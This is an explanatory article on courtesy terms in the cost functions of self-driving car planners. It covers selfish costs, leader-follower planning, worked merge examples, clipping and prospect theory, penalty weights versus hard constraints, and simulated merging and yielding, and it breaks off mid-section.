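# Courtesy terms in the objectives of self-driving cars

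## How a self-driving car weighs costs, and why a selfish one cuts people off

A courtesy term is one part of the formula that a self-driving car uses to choose its motion. It adds a penalty when the car's plan leaves another driver worse off, for instance by making that driver brake. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2018) formally defined the idea after experimental self-driving cars, once too hesitant around people, started to cut in. The reason they cut in lies in how such a car (the "robot car" in this research) compares possible motions and allows for the nearby human its plan affects (the "other driver").

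### Features, weights and replanning

A self-driving car's motion planner is the software that decides where the car goes next. It scores many candidate motions over a short stretch of time, using a formula called the cost function, and picks the one with the lowest cost. Some researchers use a reward instead, which is the cost with its sign reversed.

A common form of cost function is a weighted sum of features, each of which measures one property of the motion. For changing lanes on a motorway, Sun and colleagues used these:

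- Speed: the squared difference between the car's speed and the speed limit. Driving 4 metres per second below the limit costs four times as much as driving 2 below it.
- Comfort: the jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) and the rate of steering.
- Distance to the goal: $e^{d_g/w_l}$, where $d_g$ is the distance to the target lane and $w_l$ is the width of a lane. The value is about 2.7 when the car is one lane away and falls to 1 on arrival.
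- Safety: the sum of $e^{-d_i}$ over the surrounding cars, where $d_i$ is the distance to car $i$. A distant car adds almost nothing, and the value climbs steeply as a gap closes.

The weights determine how the car trades off these quantities, such as how much jerk it will accept to reach the target lane sooner. Engineers can choose the weights by hand or estimate them from recordings of people driving. To estimate them, they use inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the cost function under which the observed driving would be close to optimal.

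Other vehicles affect this sum only through the safety feature, which depends only on their distance from the robot car. A driver who has just braked hard to stay ten metres away adds as much to the cost as a driver who was ten metres away all along. A cost function like this, which counts only the robot car's own safety, progress and comfort, is a selfish cost.

The planner adds up the cost over a short horizon, finds the sequence of steering and pedal inputs with the lowest total, carries out the first input and then plans again from the new situation. Engineers call this receding-horizon planning, or model predictive control. In the simulations of Sun and colleagues, the car planned one second ahead, in ten steps of 0.1 seconds, and replanned at every step. *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues, 2018) replans every 0.2 seconds and uses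 a six-second horizon, because two cars that start side by side can need several seconds to draw far enough apart for a safe merge. Sadigh's doctoral dissertation, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), gives two reasons for keeping the horizon short: nobody can compute a complete policy for so complex a system, and sensors have limited range. Frequent replanning also lets the car correct for wrong forecasts. But the planner counts no costs beyond its horizon, so a one-second planner ignores braking that its manoeuvre will cause two seconds later.

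### Keeping out of the way

The cost of a motion depends on where the other vehicles will be, so the planner needs a forecast. Traditionally, the software first predicts what the people around the car will do, and the planner then finds an efficient path that stays clear of them. The prediction can be as crude as assuming that everyone keeps their current speed, or it can come from a detailed model learned from human driving. In both cases, the forecast is fixed before planning begins, so nothing the robot car might do can change it.

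This tends to produce a timid car. Suppose the robot car needs to join a lane of dense traffic in which every gap is slightly too short. It predicts that the gaps will stay too short, so every attempt to merge scores as a near-collision and the best-scoring plan is to wait. People in this position edge over until somebody makes room. *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning* (2021), a simulation study, includes a case in which the gap is too small, but the driver behind it will yield if the robot car gradually angles its front into the lane. Of the prediction models compared in the study, only the one that allowed for the driver's reaction to the robot car predicted the yielding. Sadigh describes the self-driving cars of the mid-2010s as waiting for the other driver to pass before merging, and sitting still at junctions with no way to wave anyone through.

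### The leader-follower planner of 2016

In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) replaced the fixed forecast with a model of how the other driver reacts. On a poster about the work, they compared the two approaches. A robot car that treats the human as a moving obstacle plans conservatively and merges behind, while one that models the human's response merges ahead, predicting that the human will brake.

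The most general way to describe two drivers who react to each other is as a game in which each tries to anticipate the other. Sadigh objects that solving the full game takes a prohibitive amount of computation, even in simplified versions, and that people do not solve games of this kind in everyday tasks. She and her colleagues therefore used a leader-follower model, called a Stackelberg game in economics. The robot car leads by committing to a plan for the next short stretch. The other driver follows with a best response, the motion that has the lowest cost for them given that plan.

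In symbols, let $x$ stand for the present positions and speeds of both cars, $u_R$ for the robot car's planned inputs and $u_H$ for the other driver's. Each has a cost function, $C_R$ and $C_H$. (The 2016 paper uses rewards; costs give the same result.) The other driver's best response is

$$u_H^*(x,u_R) = \arg\min_{u_H} C_H(x, u_R, u_H)$$

and the robot car chooses

$$u_R^* = \arg\min_{u_R} C_R\big(x, u_R, u_H^*(x,u_R)\big).$$

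Solving the second problem requires solving the first repeatedly, because the planner has to predict how the other driver would respond to each plan it considers. By choosing its own motion, the robot car therefore indirectly controls the human's motion too.

To improve a plan step by step, the planner needs to know how the robot car's cost changes when the plan changes slightly. That change has two parts:

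$$\frac{dC_R}{du_R} = \frac{\partial C_R}{\partial u_R} + \frac{\partial C_R}{\partial u_H}\,\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R}.$$

The first part is the direct effect of the robot car's own motion, and a planner with a fixed forecast has it too. The second part runs through the other person. It multiplies how far the other driver's motion shifts in response to the plan by how much that shift is worth to the robot car. Sadigh and colleagues obtained the shift from the fact that, at a best response, a small change in the other driver's own motion makes no difference to that driver's cost. Differentiating this condition gives

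$$\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R} = -\left[\frac{\partial^2 C_H}{\partial u_H^2}\right]^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 C_H}{\partial u_H\,\partial u_R}.$$

The planner already uses the other driver's cost function, but only to predict the braking. It does not factor in how bad the braking is for that driver when choosing a plan.

The researchers learned $C_H$ by applying inverse reinforcement learning to one person's demonstrations in a driving simulator. The features covered the road edges, the middle of the lane, speed, heading and collision avoidance. The researchers then used this one cost function for every driver the robot car might meet, a simplification that matters a good deal when real drivers respond differently.

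The optimisation produced several manoeuvres that no one had programmed. The robot car merged in front of a human driver, either to slow the human down or to reach its own goal faster. It blocked two lanes so that the human would move to a third. At an intersection it backed up slightly, which led the human to go first.

Accounts of this work often also mention a car that inches forward at intersections. That behaviour comes from a companion project, which *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) combined with the 2016 results. There the planner also earns a reward for reducing its uncertainty about what kind of driver it faces. Inching forward helps the car find out, because an attentive driver is likely to react and a distracted one may not. The car can then proceed or hold back accordingly.

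The researchers also tested the 2016 planner with ten people, two women and eight men, who drove a simulated car with a steering wheel and pedals. All were licensed drivers with at least two years' experience. In the control condition, the robot car's reward covered collision avoidance, speed and the other ordinary features. In the experimental condition, the researchers added a term for a specific effect on the human. In the first scenario, for example, the robot car lost reward in proportion to the square of the human's speed.

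| Intended effect on the human | What the robot car did | Result against the control condition |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Merged in front | Squared speed was lower: F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001 |
| Move left or right | Occupied two lanes | Position shifted in the intended direction: F(2, 227) = 55.58, p < 0.0001 |
| Cross the intersection first | Backed up slightly | More people went first: χ²(1, 129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001 |

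The participants moved the way the planner predicted in all three scenarios, although less exactly than a simulated driver who matched the model perfectly. This is good evidence that a robot car can change what people do by planning around their reactions, in short encounters with one human in a simple simulator. It is weaker evidence about selfishness, because the researchers had explicitly rewarded the car for affecting the human. The examples of the robot car cutting in only for its own progress come from the simulations. In their work on merging, Bansal and colleagues found the 2016 formulation well suited to rewards that specify a desired human behaviour, but warned that it might lead to selfish driving when the reward encodes only the car's own goals.

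### What better optimisation exposes

An example with invented numbers shows how a robot car can go from timid to aggressive without any change to its cost function. The car can wait and merge behind another driver, or cut in ahead.

| Plan | Forecast for the other driver | Cost of lost progress | Safety cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge behind | Holds speed | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Cut in ahead | Holds speed | 2 | 20 | 22 |
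| Cut in ahead | Brakes in response | 2 | 3 | 5 |

With a fixed forecast, cutting in looks dangerous, so the car waits, at a cost of 7. When the forecast includes the other driver's reaction, cutting in costs only 5, so the car cuts in. This forecast is more accurate, since the gap will open when the other driver brakes, but the table has no column for how braking affects that driver.

Sun and colleagues, including Anca Dragan, a co-author of the 2016 paper, argued that a selfish cost had caused little trouble as long as cars reacted to predictions and stayed out of everyone's way. This caution compensated for something missing from the objective. They cited the 2016 paper's line of work among their examples of cars that had started to cut people off. As models of the road and of people improve, and the planner gets better at minimising its cost, it matters more that the cost expresses what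 the designers want.

Assertive driving is not necessarily a fault. A chapter on this research in the National Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering* (2020) describes the resulting behaviour as more assertive, more efficient and "in many settings safer", and Sun and colleagues accept that going first is sometimes right. A car that never relied on anyone to make room could wait a very long time at a busy merge. Sun and colleagues object that a selfish cost leaves out what other drivers lose by making room. Going back to a fixed forecast would hide that omission again and make the car hesitant again. They instead keep the model of people's reactions and add a courtesy term, which includes the other driver's loss in the robot car's cost.

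Many recent planners are neural networks trained on large amounts of driving, and engineers no longer write out every feature by hand. These planners still use costs and rewards, often to choose between candidate motions. In the type of planner that *SparseDriveV2* (2026) describes, a scorer rates each of a fixed set of possible trajectories on measures such as closeness to human driving, safety and compliance with traffic rules, and the car follows the highest-scoring one. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues, 2026) argues that planners which mainly copy the paths of expert drivers are difficult to adapt to safety constraints at deployment. The system it presents learns a cost for motions that the car can physically reach. The older worry about optimisation still applies to these systems. *CLOVER* (2026) warns that a planner which directly maximises an imperfect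 learned score can exploit the scorer's errors.

A planner scored on how closely it matches human driving may adopt some of the consideration that human drivers show one another, even if no one has defined it. The planner in *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) lacks this source of courtesy because it learns by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a reward) and uses no human demonstrations. Whether such a planner leaves room for the driver behind depends on what its reward measures.

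## The courtesy term and a worked example of a merge

Sun and colleagues added a courtesy term to the robot car's selfish cost. The term penalizes the car for how much worse the other driver fares under its plan than they would have otherwise.

### The formula and the planning step

The robot car's total cost becomes

$$C_R = C_{self} + \lambda\, C_{court}$$

where $C_{self}$ is the selfish cost and λ, the courtesy weight, is any number from zero upwards. At λ = 0 the car is selfish again. The courtesy term is

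$$C_{court} = \max\{0,\; C_H(x,u_R,u_H) - C_H^{alt}\}.$$

$C_H$ is the other driver's cost under the robot car's plan. $C_H^{alt}$ is the lowest cost that driver could have reached in the comparison case, an imagined situation such as the same road without the robot car. The "max" clips the term to zero whenever the other driver is no worse off than in the comparison case.

In Sun and colleagues' simulations, the other driver's cost had the same kinds of features as the robot car's. So when the other driver brakes hard, the jerk and lost speed add to the robot car's total cost. A close pass also adds to it, even if nobody brakes, because the other driver's cost has its own safety feature.

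Each planning step starts from the current positions and speeds, the two cost functions, the comparison case and λ. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. The planner works out $C_H^{alt}$. This number does not depend on the robot car's plan, so one calculation serves for every candidate.
2. For a candidate plan, it predicts the other driver's best response.
3. It scores that response with $C_H$, subtracts $C_H^{alt}$ and replaces a negative result with zero.
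4. It multiplies the result by λ and adds the selfish cost of the plan.
5. It compares the totals and returns the steering and pedal inputs with the lowest one.

Because the planner starts afresh at every step, it keeps no record of inconvenience that the car has already caused.

Steering and pedal inputs vary continuously, so a planner can't try every candidate plan. A planner that improves a plan in small steps also needs to know how $C_H$ changes when the plan changes slightly. This change, like the change in the robot car's own cost, has a direct part and a part that comes through the other driver's response. The second part vanishes here because $\partial C_H/\partial u_H$ is zero at a best response, unless the driver is at a physical limit, such as full braking. The courtesy term therefore adds only λ times the direct effect of the robot car's motion on the other driver's cost to the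 change in the objective, and adds nothing while clipping holds the term at zero. The planner still has to work out how the driver's response shifts, but only for the selfish part of the objective.

The courtesy term thus measures inconvenience after the other driver has adapted as well as possible. A driver who reacts late or brakes harder than necessary has a higher cost than the planner calculated, even if $C_H$ describes their preferences perfectly.

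Sun and colleagues solved the problem approximately, by optimising one car's inputs while holding the other's fixed, and then swapping. As described, this procedure can settle on two motions that are each the best reply to the other. A leader that anticipated the follower's reaction might choose a different plan, so the simulated behaviour may differ somewhat from what the formula prescribes.

### Three ways to merge

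Suppose a robot car has to merge into a lane where another driver is approaching. It can cut in tightly, merge ahead with a larger gap, or wait and merge behind. If the robot car didn't disturb the other driver, that driver would still have a cost of 3, because they may be driving below the speed limit or have other cars nearby. All the numbers are invented.

| Plan | Selfish cost | Other driver's cost | Courtesy term | Total |
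|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in tightly | 2 | 9 | 9 − 3 = 6 | 2 + 6λ |
| Merge with a larger gap | 4 | 5 | 5 − 3 = 2 | 4 + 2λ |
| Merge behind | 7 | 3 | 3 − 3 = 0 | 7 |

A selfish car cuts in tightly. Leaving a larger gap would raise its own cost by 2 and lower the other driver's by 4, so the car prefers the larger gap once λ exceeds 2/4, or 0.5. Merging behind would raise the car's cost by another 3 and lower the other driver's by only another 2, so the car merges behind only if λ exceeds 3/2, or 1.5. At λ = 1, the total is 8 for cutting in tightly, 6 for leaving the larger gap and 7 for merging behind, so the car leaves the larger gap.

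The courtesy weight λ is the largest increase in its own cost that the robot car will accept to reduce the other driver's cost by one unit. As λ rises, the car first makes the concessions that add little to its own cost for each unit they spare the other driver, and later those that add more.

Raising λ can never make the chosen plan less courteous, whatever numbers are in the table. If a higher weight made the car switch to a plan with a larger courtesy term, that plan's selfish cost would have to be low enough to make up for the heavier penalty. The plan would then have had an even greater advantage at the lower weight, so the car would already have chosen it. This argument applies to a single planning step with exact optimisation, but not to a whole drive, where different choices lead to different situations.

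The car will never choose some compromises, whatever the value of λ. If the larger gap cost the robot car 5.5 instead of 4, the car would switch directly from cutting in tightly to merging behind at a λ of about 0.83. At that λ, those two plans each total 7, while the larger gap totals about 7.2. The larger gap's cost to each driver is between the costs of the other two plans, but its total is never the lowest. An engineer who wanted the car to choose it would have to change the cost functions.

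The two drivers' cost functions have no common unit, so λ = 1 does not mean equal concern for both drivers. If the other driver's costs were 90, 50 and 30 (the same preferences on a scale ten times larger), the switches would come at λ = 0.05 and λ = 0.15, though nothing on the road would have changed. A value of λ means little without its cost functions, which is one reason it is hard to set by hand and why researchers have tried learning it from recorded driving.

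### Why the term stops at zero

Clipping means that the robot car is penalized for making the other driver worse off but not rewarded for making them better off. None of the three plans above makes the other driver better off, so we need a fourth to show the effect of clipping. Suppose a third car is about to squeeze in front of the other driver, and the robot car can hold it back. Doing so gives the robot car a cost of 9 and lowers the other driver's cost to 1, which is 2 below the undisturbed level.

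With clipping, the courtesy term for this plan is 0 and the total is 9, so the car never chooses it over merging behind, which totals 7 at every λ. Without clipping, the term would be −2 and the total 9 − 2λ, and the car would choose to hold back the third car once λ exceeded 1.25.

Sun and colleagues base their case for clipping on prospect theory, a psychological theory that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Losses weigh more than gains of the same size, which is called loss aversion. If the comparison case is the other driver's reference point, extra inconvenience matters more to that driver than extra convenience. Sun and colleagues conclude that a courteous car should give more weight to avoiding extra inconvenience than to providing extra convenience.

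The asymmetry itself is well documented. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, asked 25 graduate students to choose between gambles and sure sums of money. In one set of problems, the students stated how large a win would make them accept an even chance of losing a fixed amount. For a possible loss of $100, the median answer was $202. With the median estimates from the whole experiment filled in, the value of a gain or loss $x$ is

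$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{0.88} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88} & \text{if } x < 0. \end{cases}$$

The factor of 2.25 is the loss-aversion coefficient. In *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) combined 607 estimates of it from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95 percent probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102.

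These numbers support a weaker formula than the one Sun and colleagues wrote. In prospect theory, gains count for roughly half as much as losses, whereas clipping gives them no weight. If the planner weighted the fourth plan's gain at 1/2.25 of a loss, the plan's total would be about 9 − 0.89λ. The car would do favours less readily, but it would still hold back the third car once λ passed 2.25.

The courtesy term also omits the exponent of 0.88. With the exponent, each further unit of loss hurts a little less than the one before, so a loss of 6 feels about 2.6 times as bad as a loss of 2. The courtesy term counts it as three times as bad. The formula therefore borrows one feature of the theory and exaggerates it, though only slightly. The exact figures can't be expected to carry over to braking anyway, because the original experiments concerned money.

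Sun and colleagues present courtesy as a way to allow for human irrationality, but their planner assumes that other drivers are perfectly rational and will choose the motion that best serves their own objective. Clipping changes what the courtesy term counts, but not the response the planner predicts to any given plan. If loss aversion makes real drivers react differently to a car that cuts in, the planner will still predict that reaction incorrectly.

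Even a formula that matched the psychology exactly would not settle what a car should minimise, because prospect theory describes how people choose. Deriving an objective for a car from it requires a further premise, for instance that the car should weigh outcomes as the affected person feels them. This premise has some merit, because if drivers mind being cut up more than they enjoy being let in, a planner that treats the two alike understates the harm.

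However, the theory's creators, Tversky and Kahneman, did not regard people's actual choices as a standard to follow. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, they point out that people's preferences often change with the description of a problem, even when the outcomes stay the same. They consider consistency across descriptions essential to a theory of how people should choose. Since real choices often lack this consistency, they conclude that no single theory can be right about both how people choose and how they should.

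There is some evidence on how people weigh losses when they choose for somebody else, which is closer to the robot car's position. *Deciding for Others Reduces Loss Aversion* (Andersson, Holm and colleagues, 2016) reports a large experiment with real payments and randomly drawn members of the Danish population. People who decided for others took more risk than people who decided for themselves when losses were possible, but the two groups chose alike when losses were excluded. The researchers suggest that loss aversion is a bias driven by emotion, which is weaker when the outcome falls on another person.

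On that reading, clipping would give the car a bias that people partly lose when they act for someone else. But the other driver still feels the full loss, and the experiment involved gambles, not trade-offs between one person's convenience and another's. The experiment weakens the argument from psychology but does not establish that gains and losses should count equally.

A better defence of clipping is based on responsibility. Most people would blame a driver who forces someone else to brake, but not one who fails to do a stranger a favour. The robot car may also have a passenger, and with a high λ and no clipping, it would delay that passenger to improve other people's journeys. Both are moral premises about what the car should do, and someone who thinks benefits should count as much as harms can reject them.

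Research on side effects in AI uses the same formula without any psychology. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) studied agents penalised for disrupting their surroundings while carrying out a task. One of their penalties applies $\max(d, 0)$ to each loss of value $d$, which penalises decreases and ignores increases, while another uses $|d|$ and penalises change in either direction. They treat the choice between these as a design choice separate from what to measure.

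Some planners for cars do penalise change in either direction. *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data* (2020) defines courtesy as avoiding interruption to the other driver's original plan. It compares two probability distributions over the other driver's actions, one with the robot car present and one without it, and the courtesy reward is

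$$e^{-D_{KL}}$$

where $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how far two distributions differ. The reward is 1 when the robot car changes nothing and falls towards 0 as the distributions move apart. Holding back the third car could lower this reward, because the other driver would behave differently, even though they would be better off.

The formula of Sun and colleagues applies clipping to the other driver's total cost over the whole planning horizon, so an early gain can still cancel a later loss. If a plan lowers the other driver's cost by 2 in the first half-second and raises it by 2 in the next, the courtesy term is zero.

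### What a finite weight cannot rule out

At λ = 2, the robot car in the merge example waits and merges behind. Suppose its lane is about to end, so that finding a larger gap costs it 12 instead of 4, and merging behind costs it 20 instead of 7. Cutting in tightly still costs it 2, and the other driver's costs are the same as before. The totals are now 14 for cutting in tightly, 16 for finding a larger gap and 20 for merging behind, so the car cuts in tightly, and the other driver is as badly off as with a selfish car.

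In general, the robot car picks the plan that is more inconvenient for the other driver whenever its own gain from that plan is larger than λ times the extra inconvenience. For any finite λ, a large enough gain for the robot car will outweigh any amount of inconvenience for the other driver.

Designers often want this flexibility. Krakovna and colleagues explain the advantage with an agent that should not break a vase to save a few steps, but has to break eggs to make an omelette. A strict ban on irreversible changes would forbid the omelette no matter how valuable it was, whereas a penalty of suitable size protects the vase and permits the omelette. Similarly, a strict ban on making other drivers worse off could leave a car with no permitted way to join a busy road, since every way of merging may force somebody to slow down.

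The same flexibility is dangerous when it applies to collisions. The objective of Sun and colleagues treats safety as one more weighted feature. For each surrounding car at each moment, that feature is $e^{-d_i}$, which is at most 1, even at zero distance. A crash therefore adds a finite penalty, which enough progress could outweigh. The courtesy term increases the penalty for passing close to the other driver, because that driver's cost function includes safety too, but it sets no minimum distance. A plan can also be dangerous when its courtesy term is zero, for example if the car swerves towards a roadside barrier without disturbing the other driver.

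Under certain conditions, a very large λ works as a ban. Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger (2025), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation*, restate a standard result about penalties of the form $\max(0, g)$, where the constraint is $g \le 0$. If the penalty's weight is at least as large as the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, any solution of the problem with the constraint also solves the problem with the penalty. The multiplier is roughly the rate at which the best achievable cost would fall if the constraint were loosened slightly.

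The courtesy term has this form, with $g$ equal to the other driver's cost minus their cost in the comparison case. In the original merge, any λ above 1.5 gives the same choice as a rule that the other driver must be no worse off. When the lane is about to end, the threshold rises to 4, because merging behind then raises the robot car's cost by 8 compared with the larger gap and lowers the other driver's cost by 2. A weight of 2 is therefore enough in the original merge but too low when the lane is about to end. Engineers who choose λ in advance cannot know the highest threshold the car will meet.

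The result also requires that some plan satisfies the constraint, a condition that *Implementation of soft-constrained MPC for Tracking using its semi-banded problem structure* (2024) states. If every merge makes the other driver worse off, a strict rule leaves the planner with no plan. A penalty still lets it choose the best merge available, which is a practical reason to use penalties for courtesy.

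Planners that need a firm limit on collisions impose it outside the cost function. *Interactive Joint Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) uses its cost function to penalize nearby road users' acceleration and jerk, and how far they depart from the paths predicted for them without considering the robot car's plan. It treats collision avoidance and lane boundaries as separate constraints.

*Courteous MPC for Autonomous Driving with CBF-inspired Risk Assessment* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) uses a single measure of collision risk as both a constraint and a weighted penalty in the planner's cost. The measure allows for errors in the observed positions and speeds of other vehicles by averaging over the worst share α of possible cases. The planner must keep it at or below zero, and the penalty encourages the car to leave more room than this limit requires. This idea of courtesy is narrower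 than Sun and colleagues' because it covers the risk to other drivers but not their lost time or comfort.

With this arrangement, the robot car cannot choose a plan that breaks the limit, however much the plan would reduce the car's own cost. The limit is probabilistic, however. Zhang and colleagues prove that a car that starts in a safe state and meets the constraint has at least a 1 − α probability of staying safe from any one other vehicle during a single time step. Over $k$ steps, the guaranteed minimum falls to $(1-α)^k$. With α at 0.1, the value in their illustrations, that is 90 percent for one step and about 35 percent for ten.

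## What changes when the car merges, turns and yields

Sun and colleagues simulated a courteous robot car and a selfish one (λ = 0) in the same traffic situations to see what the courtesy term does. The other driver was also simulated and always gave the best response to the robot car's plan.

### Lane changes and a left turn

The simulated world was one-tenth of real size, with a speed limit of 1.0 metre per second, a maximum acceleration of 0.5 m/s² and maximum braking of 1.0 m/s². At full size, the speed limit would be 36 km/h and the maximum braking would be about as hard as a car can manage on dry tarmac. Both drivers looked one second ahead.

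In the first lane change, both cars start at 0.85 m/s and the robot car has to move into the other driver's lane. The selfish car merges just in front, and the other driver brakes. With a moderate λ, the robot car still merges in front but leaves a larger gap, so the other driver doesn't have to brake hard. With the highest λ, the gap is large enough for the other driver to keep their speed.

Sun and colleagues also plotted the other driver's inconvenience (the size of the courtesy term) against λ. It fell as λ rose. Theory guarantees this only for a single planning step, but the plot indicates that it also held for the whole manoeuvre in this scenario.

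In the second lane change, both cars start at 0.9 m/s. The selfish car speeds up and cuts in, and the other driver brakes. The courteous car slows down and merges behind.

At full size, the two starting speeds differ by less than 2 km/h, yet the courteous car goes first in one case and second in the other. The speed limit probably explains this. To open a gap without slowing the other driver, the courteous car has to drive faster than they do. From 0.85 m/s it can gain 0.15 metres a second on them without breaking the limit, but from 0.9 m/s it can gain only 0.1 metres a second, so the same gap takes 50% longer to open. At some point, dropping back becomes the better way to leave the other driver undisturbed.

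The third scenario is a left turn across the path of a driver going straight. The selfish car turns at once and makes the other driver brake, while the courteous car waits in the middle of the intersection until the other driver has passed.

These simulations show that the term works as intended when its assumptions hold. They can't show how people would respond, because the simulated driver minimised exactly the cost function that the planner used to predict them. Sun and colleagues also give no figures for what courtesy cost the robot car. Merging behind and waiting to turn both take time, but the paper does not report how much. (They simulated a right turn and a blocked lane as well, where the outcome depends on the choice of comparison case.)

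### What a one-second look-ahead leaves out

The planner's one-second horizon is just long enough for an emergency stop from the speed limit in this simulated world. A gentle stop at 2 m/s², a rate for full-size cars, would take five seconds, so most of the mild braking that a merge causes happens beyond that horizon.

Suppose a full-size robot car merges 12 metres ahead of another driver while going 1.5 m/s slower. If neither car changes speed, the gap will shrink to 3 metres after six seconds, so the other driver will have to brake unless the robot car speeds up. After one second the gap is still 10.5 metres, which looks harmless. Replanning helps the robot car detect the problem later, but by then it is already in the lane and can no longer choose to merge behind.

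The simulated driver has the same short horizon and reacts only to what will matter within a second. A real driver might slow down as soon as the robot car starts to drift towards their lane, a small inconvenience that the simulation leaves out.

A short horizon can also make the car too courteous, because each calculation includes only part of the robot car's wait. Suppose waiting has a cost of 2 per second for the robot car, and pulling out would impose a cost of 5 on the next driver in a steady stream of traffic. With λ at 1, the planner compares 2 with 5 and waits, then does the same a second later. After ten seconds, the robot car has accumulated a cost of 20 to spare another driver a cost of 5.

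A longer horizon, such as the six seconds that Bansal and colleagues used, reduces both problems. *Analytical Formulation of Autonomous Vehicle Freeway Merging Control with State-Dependent Discharge Rates* (2025) goes further and treats the whole merge as a single decision problem. It works backwards from the final state to find the sequence of decisions that minimizes a combination of delay and crash risk. The model accounts for the queue that forms when a merging car disrupts the main lane, and for the resulting drop in the number of vehicles per hour that get past that point. It therefore counts the harm to traffic behind the merge as lost flow rather than as harm to any particular driver.

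### Choosing whom to merge in front of

A merging car can also reduce conflict by looking for a driver who will accept the merge. *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a self-driving car that estimates the driving styles of main-road drivers as it approaches from a ramp. The simulated drivers differ in the time gap they prefer to keep from the car in front.

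In one simulation, the robot car accelerates after about two seconds to try to merge ahead of an aggressive driver. Half a second later, that driver speeds up to close the gap. The robot car revises its estimate and merges ahead of a more conservative driver further back. When all the drivers on the main road are aggressive and unwilling to let it in, the robot car keeps slowing down until it can join, so it merges later.

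The paper argues that this strategy improves acceptance because it is closer to what human drivers expect. The strategy avoids a contest with a driver who has refused to make room, but it is not courtesy as Sun and colleagues define it. The robot car picks conservative drivers because they are less likely to resist. It may inconvenience them more, since a driver who prefers a long gap has to drop back further to restore it than one who is content with a short gap.

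### Making room for a merging car

The robot car can also already be on the main road when another driver is trying to join. Slowing down to let that driver in does them a favour, whereas merging ahead of another driver inconveniences them.

*Autonomous Vehicle Social Behavior for Highway Entrance Ramp Management* (Wei, Dolan and Litkouhi, 2013) describes an early planner for this situation. It generates candidate strategies, predicts how the surrounding cars would react to each, and picks the one with the lowest cost. In 10,000 random simulated scenarios, it did 41.7 percent better than planners that ignored social behaviour. The researchers measured this improvement with cost functions they chose themselves, so it can't be converted into seconds saved or braking avoided.

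Menéndez-Romero, Sezer and colleagues (2018), in *Courtesy Behavior for Highly Automated Vehicles on Highway Interchanges*, reduced the problem to two choices for each driver. The robot car either cooperates, by slowing down or changing lane to open a gap, or carries on as before. The merging driver either yields or merges in front. If $a$ is the robot car's choice and $b$ the merging driver's, the robot car picks

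$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_b p(b \mid a)\,U(a,b)$$

where $U$ is the combined utility of the drivers involved and $p(b \mid a)$ is the probability of the merging driver's choice given the robot car's.

Many planners account only for the merging driver's most likely action, which can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose, as an invented example, that the merging driver has an 80 percent chance of yielding if the robot car carries on. Carrying on has a combined utility of 10 if the driver yields and −50 if they force their way in. Making room has a combined utility of about 6 whatever the driver does. A planner that uses only the most likely outcome compares 10 with 6 and carries on. But the expected utility of carrying on is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2, so under the rule above the car should make room.

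Menéndez-Romero and colleagues, who worked at BMW and the University of Freiburg, added their method to two existing planners and tested it in simulation and on a real vehicle. They report that it improved comfort for the traffic as a whole and reduced critical situations without considerably reducing the robot car's own comfort. The real-world trials are stronger evidence than simulation alone that a car can carry out such a plan, but they do not establish that the merging drivers noticed or appreciated it.

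"Courtesy" in this work means making room when that is best for the drivers as a group. The definition uses no comparison case or clipping, so the planner will also do other drivers favours.

Jiang, Xie and Evans (2023), in *A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles (CAV) considering courtesy, ethics, and fairness*, used explicit yielding rules instead. A car that needs to change lanes sends a request to the car behind the gap, which decides whether to yield. The rules depend on how much speed each car would gain or lose:

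- Egoism: the car yields if its own loss of speed is below a preset limit, its courtesy level.
- Altruism: the car yields if the other car's gain in speed is below the courtesy level.
- Local utilitarianism: the car yields if the two changes in speed add up to a gain.

Suppose yielding would slow one car by 3 m/s and let another speed up from 5 to 11 m/s. With a courtesy level of 5 m/s, the first car yields under egoism, because its loss of 3 m/s is less than 5. Under altruism it refuses, because the other car's gain of 6 m/s is more than 5. Under local utilitarianism it yields, because the net gain is 3 m/s. The name "altruism" is misleading, because the rule refuses to let in the cars that would gain the most.

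Jiang and colleagues also defined two rules based on fairness, local maximin and local egalitarianism, and simulated the rules on a motorway with roadworks and three stretches where traffic streams cross. Local utilitarianism performed best on traffic flow, safety and fairness. It resembles a courtesy term with equal weights and no clipping, and it avoids incompatible units because it measures both cars' interests in metres per second. However, it doesn't limit how much speed a car gives up for another. A car would give up 20 m/s to let another gain 21, whereas under egoism it can never lose more than the courtesy level.

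Every vehicle in these simulations was automated and could receive requests, so the results may not carry over to roads where most drivers are human.

### Giving up the right of way

At an intersection without traffic lights, a queue can form on the side road because the main road has priority. A driver on the main road sometimes stops to let a car out, which may also free the cars queuing behind it. In *Courteous Behavior of Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections via Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Welschehold and colleagues (2021) trained a central controller to make self-driving cars do this. The controller doesn't instruct human drivers, who follow the road signs as usual.

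The controller collects the position, speed, route and waiting time of every vehicle within 150 metres of a three-way intersection. Once a second, it either keeps the normal priorities or orders the robot cars on certain priority routes to stop. A robot car that is already too close to the stop line drives on despite the order.

The controller learns from a reward for each vehicle that gets through the intersection:

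$$r = 0.0027\,T + 0.946$$

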